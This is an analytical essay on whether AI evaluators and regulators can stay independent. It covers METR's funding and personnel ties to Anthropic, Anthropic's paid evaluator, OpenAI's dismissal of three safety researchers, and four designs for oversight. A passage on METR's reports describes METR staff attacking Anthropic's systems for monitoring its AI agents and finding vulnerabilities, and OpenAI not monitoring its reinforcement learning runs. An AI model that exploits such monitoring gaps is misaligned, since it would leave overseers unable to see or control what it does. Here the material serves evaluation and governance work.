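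Trade secrets are a legitimate worry, but the information that shows how dangerous a model is may also be what a competitor would most like to know. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to share the missing material. In a letter sent on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of Parliament must therefore take METR's word, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

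In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot with several companies, METR acknowledged that its need for access and for strong working relationships with them had influenced the pilot's design. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option". It also removed some details that supported its main claims without noting each removal. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but to notify them, not to ask for their approval.

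METR also tells its staff, in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), to comment on laboratories only from public information and to avoid sweeping statements about which is ahead. The policy is sensible for an organisation that holds other people's secrets, but it means some of the best-informed outsiders can say little beyond their official reports.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Foundations, pooled charitable funds and wealthy individuals pay for most of its work, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million of new commitments over six months.

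METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Gyges (2026) makes the fullest case against METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and points out that this use is worth millions of dollars. Free use of a model to test it is hardly a gift, but METR also uses the allowance for its own research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to pay for that use.

Critics have focused more on METR's donors. In September the Substack writer Kevin Bass traced its funding to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it, and cited a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8 per cent of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that he doesn't benefit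 from them personally. Gyges found one route for the money. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Moskovitz funds, paid for a programme at the research institute RAND, and that programme granted METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. According to Townhall, the fund directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. METR's published policy bans donations from AI companies and their employees but does not mention their investors.

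The organisations also share people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and one of its recent recruits came from Anthropic (Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*). Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) extends the charge to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He finds that several of their boards share members and that many of the organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made the risks of AI one of its main causes.

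METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR hires from the same small pool as the companies because their safety arguments are increasingly complex, and that it must compete with them on pay for people who might otherwise work there.

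Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. That is probably right, though accountants also take fees from the companies they audit, which METR refuses to do. The shared donors do not obviously make METR lenient. They fund it because they think advanced AI is dangerous, which should make it quicker to criticise developers in general. A more plausible bias is that METR goes easier on Anthropic than on its rivals, because its friends and donors regard Anthropic as the responsible company.

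Accenture has the opposite problem, since Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs and describes holding equity in the company as a conflict of interest. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but that might be harder for Faculty, the smaller AI business within Accenture that does the work.

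Research on pollution audits supports pooled funding. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment with the state regulator, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three co-authors assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and re-checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the change in payment may not have been the main cause. Re-checking would also be harder in AI, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is.

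### What METR has published, and the OpenAI dismissals

METR's reports are better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in March 2026 METR reported several new vulnerabilities. In October it published similar findings about OpenAI, after a test with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since started monitoring all of these runs for its most capable models. In November METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

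These findings count against the idea that METR is a front for Anthropic. But a company can fix its monitoring and carry on, so a finding that ought to stop a release would be a harder test of METR's independence. Companies can also influence a report without changing its conclusions. RBC-Ukraine, summarising Reuters, reported that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident, although the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

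Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

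Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a confidentiality rule while telling METR things it needed to know. Either way, other employees may now be more careful with evaluators. A few days later, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would give employees a channel the company had approved in advance. These interviews would be of limited use, though, if the company could later discipline employees for what they said.

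Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges replies that bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. This objection would hold even if METR and Anthropic shared no donors or friends. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.

### Four designs for oversight

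A law could remove the developer's power to dismiss its overseer, but each of the main proposals could be captured in its own way.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the overseer | Likeliest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency reviews models | Taxpayers | The government | Staff hope for industry jobs, or the agency relies on companies' information |
| Licensed private assessors | Developers | Developers, from a licensed list | Developers favour lenient assessors |
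| Private governance, as Dean Ball proposes | Probably developers | Developers, who may also opt out | Certifiers compete on leniency, and certification brings legal protection |
| Liability through the courts | The losing side, mostly | Nobody in advance | Companies lobby for immunity or keep the evidence |

A government agency, as in Josh Gottheimer's proposal for mandatory government review, would not need the companies' money or permission. But it would need staff who understand the models, and the companies can pay them far more. One expert told Wei and colleagues that job moves between government and AI companies might eventually reach the scale seen in the defence industry, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets one line of a law. An agency can also serve the current president instead of the public.

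The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private assessors, which can pay industry salaries and so may find it easier to hire. But developers would choose and pay their assessors, so licensing more of them to shorten the queue for small developers would also make it easier to shop for a lenient one. Amuse on X suggests periodically testing the assessors' own performance and requiring them to give written reasons for consequential decisions. The tests would serve the same purpose as the re-checks in Gujarat. The bill relies instead on the Government Accountability Office to review the assessor market each year, including assessors' independence. Neither the developers nor the Commerce Department would control the office's findings, but the office could only report problems for others to act on.

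*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer that met one body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball thinks traditional regulators would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach works best, so he wants to try several. A private body could also pass safety information between companies that fear breaking antitrust law by sharing it directly.

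Ball's scheme includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but developers would still have a strong incentive to seek the least demanding certificate that protected them from lawsuits. The protection covers only misuse by customers, but that would include many of the disasters people fear from AI, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The scheme therefore depends on whether the government would withdraw its authorisation from a lax certifier whose clients were the most powerful companies in the industry.

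Courts are harder to capture than regulators, since no single official decides every case and companies cannot choose their judge. But liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company owns, as Shavell pointed out, and victims must prove their case with evidence that the company often holds.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model the problem of evidence. An AI supplier decides how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. Its customers decide how closely to monitor the product, and monitor less if switching suppliers is expensive, because complaining gets them little. The regulator can punish the supplier only when evidence turns up. The supplier's effort is then

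effort to prevent harm = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (exposure through evidence from the supplier and its customers + exposure through independent audits)

In Burnat and Davidson's illustration, a supplier does only as much as it must to look compliant. The chance of harm is 60 per cent if the supplier does nothing, and it falls only to 37 per cent when switching costs are high and there is no independent audit. Easier switching lowers it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These values are invented, and the last result depends on the auditors being honest. They acknowledge elsewhere that companies can capture auditors, which would defeat the purpose of the audits.

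In their model, liability for actual harm also increases the supplier's effort, even where checking is weak. This is a reason to be cautious about Ball's bargain, which trades some of that liability for checks the developer helps to choose. Liability and audits fail for different reasons, so a law that kept both would be harder to capture than a law with only one.

### Safeguards that would help any overseer

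Wei and colleagues emphasize public expertise most. They recommend fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that houses CAISI, and giving universities and auditors independent money and computing power. These measures would address two of the most common channels of influence in their interviews, agenda-setting and dependence on industry's computing power. They would not stop officials from absorbing the industry's outlook, which many interviewees thought no targeted measure could prevent.

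Publishing companies' contacts with officials, and the drafts they submit, would cost much less. Most of the interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough to curb influence, but it would at least show who shaped a law. The public learned what OpenAI had asked of the EU in 2022, and what Anthropic was proposing to Congress this year, only because journalists obtained the documents. Nobody outside the legislature knows whose objection removed the audits from California's SB 53.

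Limits on job moves are harder to design, because a long ban would discourage the experts an agency needs from joining it. Wei and colleagues suggest stronger and better enforced restrictions on what officials may do after leaving government. One interviewee said that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older industries because they do not know the AI business. Banning officials from holding shares in companies they regulate would have smaller drawbacks, and would end one of the conflicts of interest that Birhane and colleagues recorded.

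The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy, called tripartism, in the early 1990s. A public-interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same power to sue the company. Companies could try to capture the group too, so rival groups could compete for the role. Texas has something similar, a state-funded office that represents policyholders in insurance regulation. Daniel Schwarcz studied such programmes for the book that Carpenter and Moss edited, and thought they could help if legislators designed them well. Under such an arrangement for AI, a representative bound to secrecy could have read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from Parliament.

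In a study published in November 2026, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence than other organisations in public comments on AI rules, which gives some idea of where such a representative would be most useful. They began with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the citations, and about four in five were correct when compared with a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter cited, adjusting for the length of the comment and for differences between organisations and between proposals.

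| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 |
| Trade association | 1.7 |
| Business | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. Businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses. The study cannot show whether officials used any of this evidence, because many of the proposals have not led to rules.

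Public-interest groups therefore seem able to compete in formal comments on AI, and paying them to write more would probably achieve little. The money would do more where they are usually absent. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the most important stage was before anyone drafted a proposal, when the most powerful companies can frame the question.

These safeguards are mostly designed for an agency that is trying to regulate, but corrosive capture often leads an agency to do nothing. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, who also wrote for Carpenter and Moss's book, have argued that the White House office that reviews draft rules should also examine agencies' failures to act. That would help only if the White House wanted the rules, and companies can lobby the reviewing office as easily as the agency.
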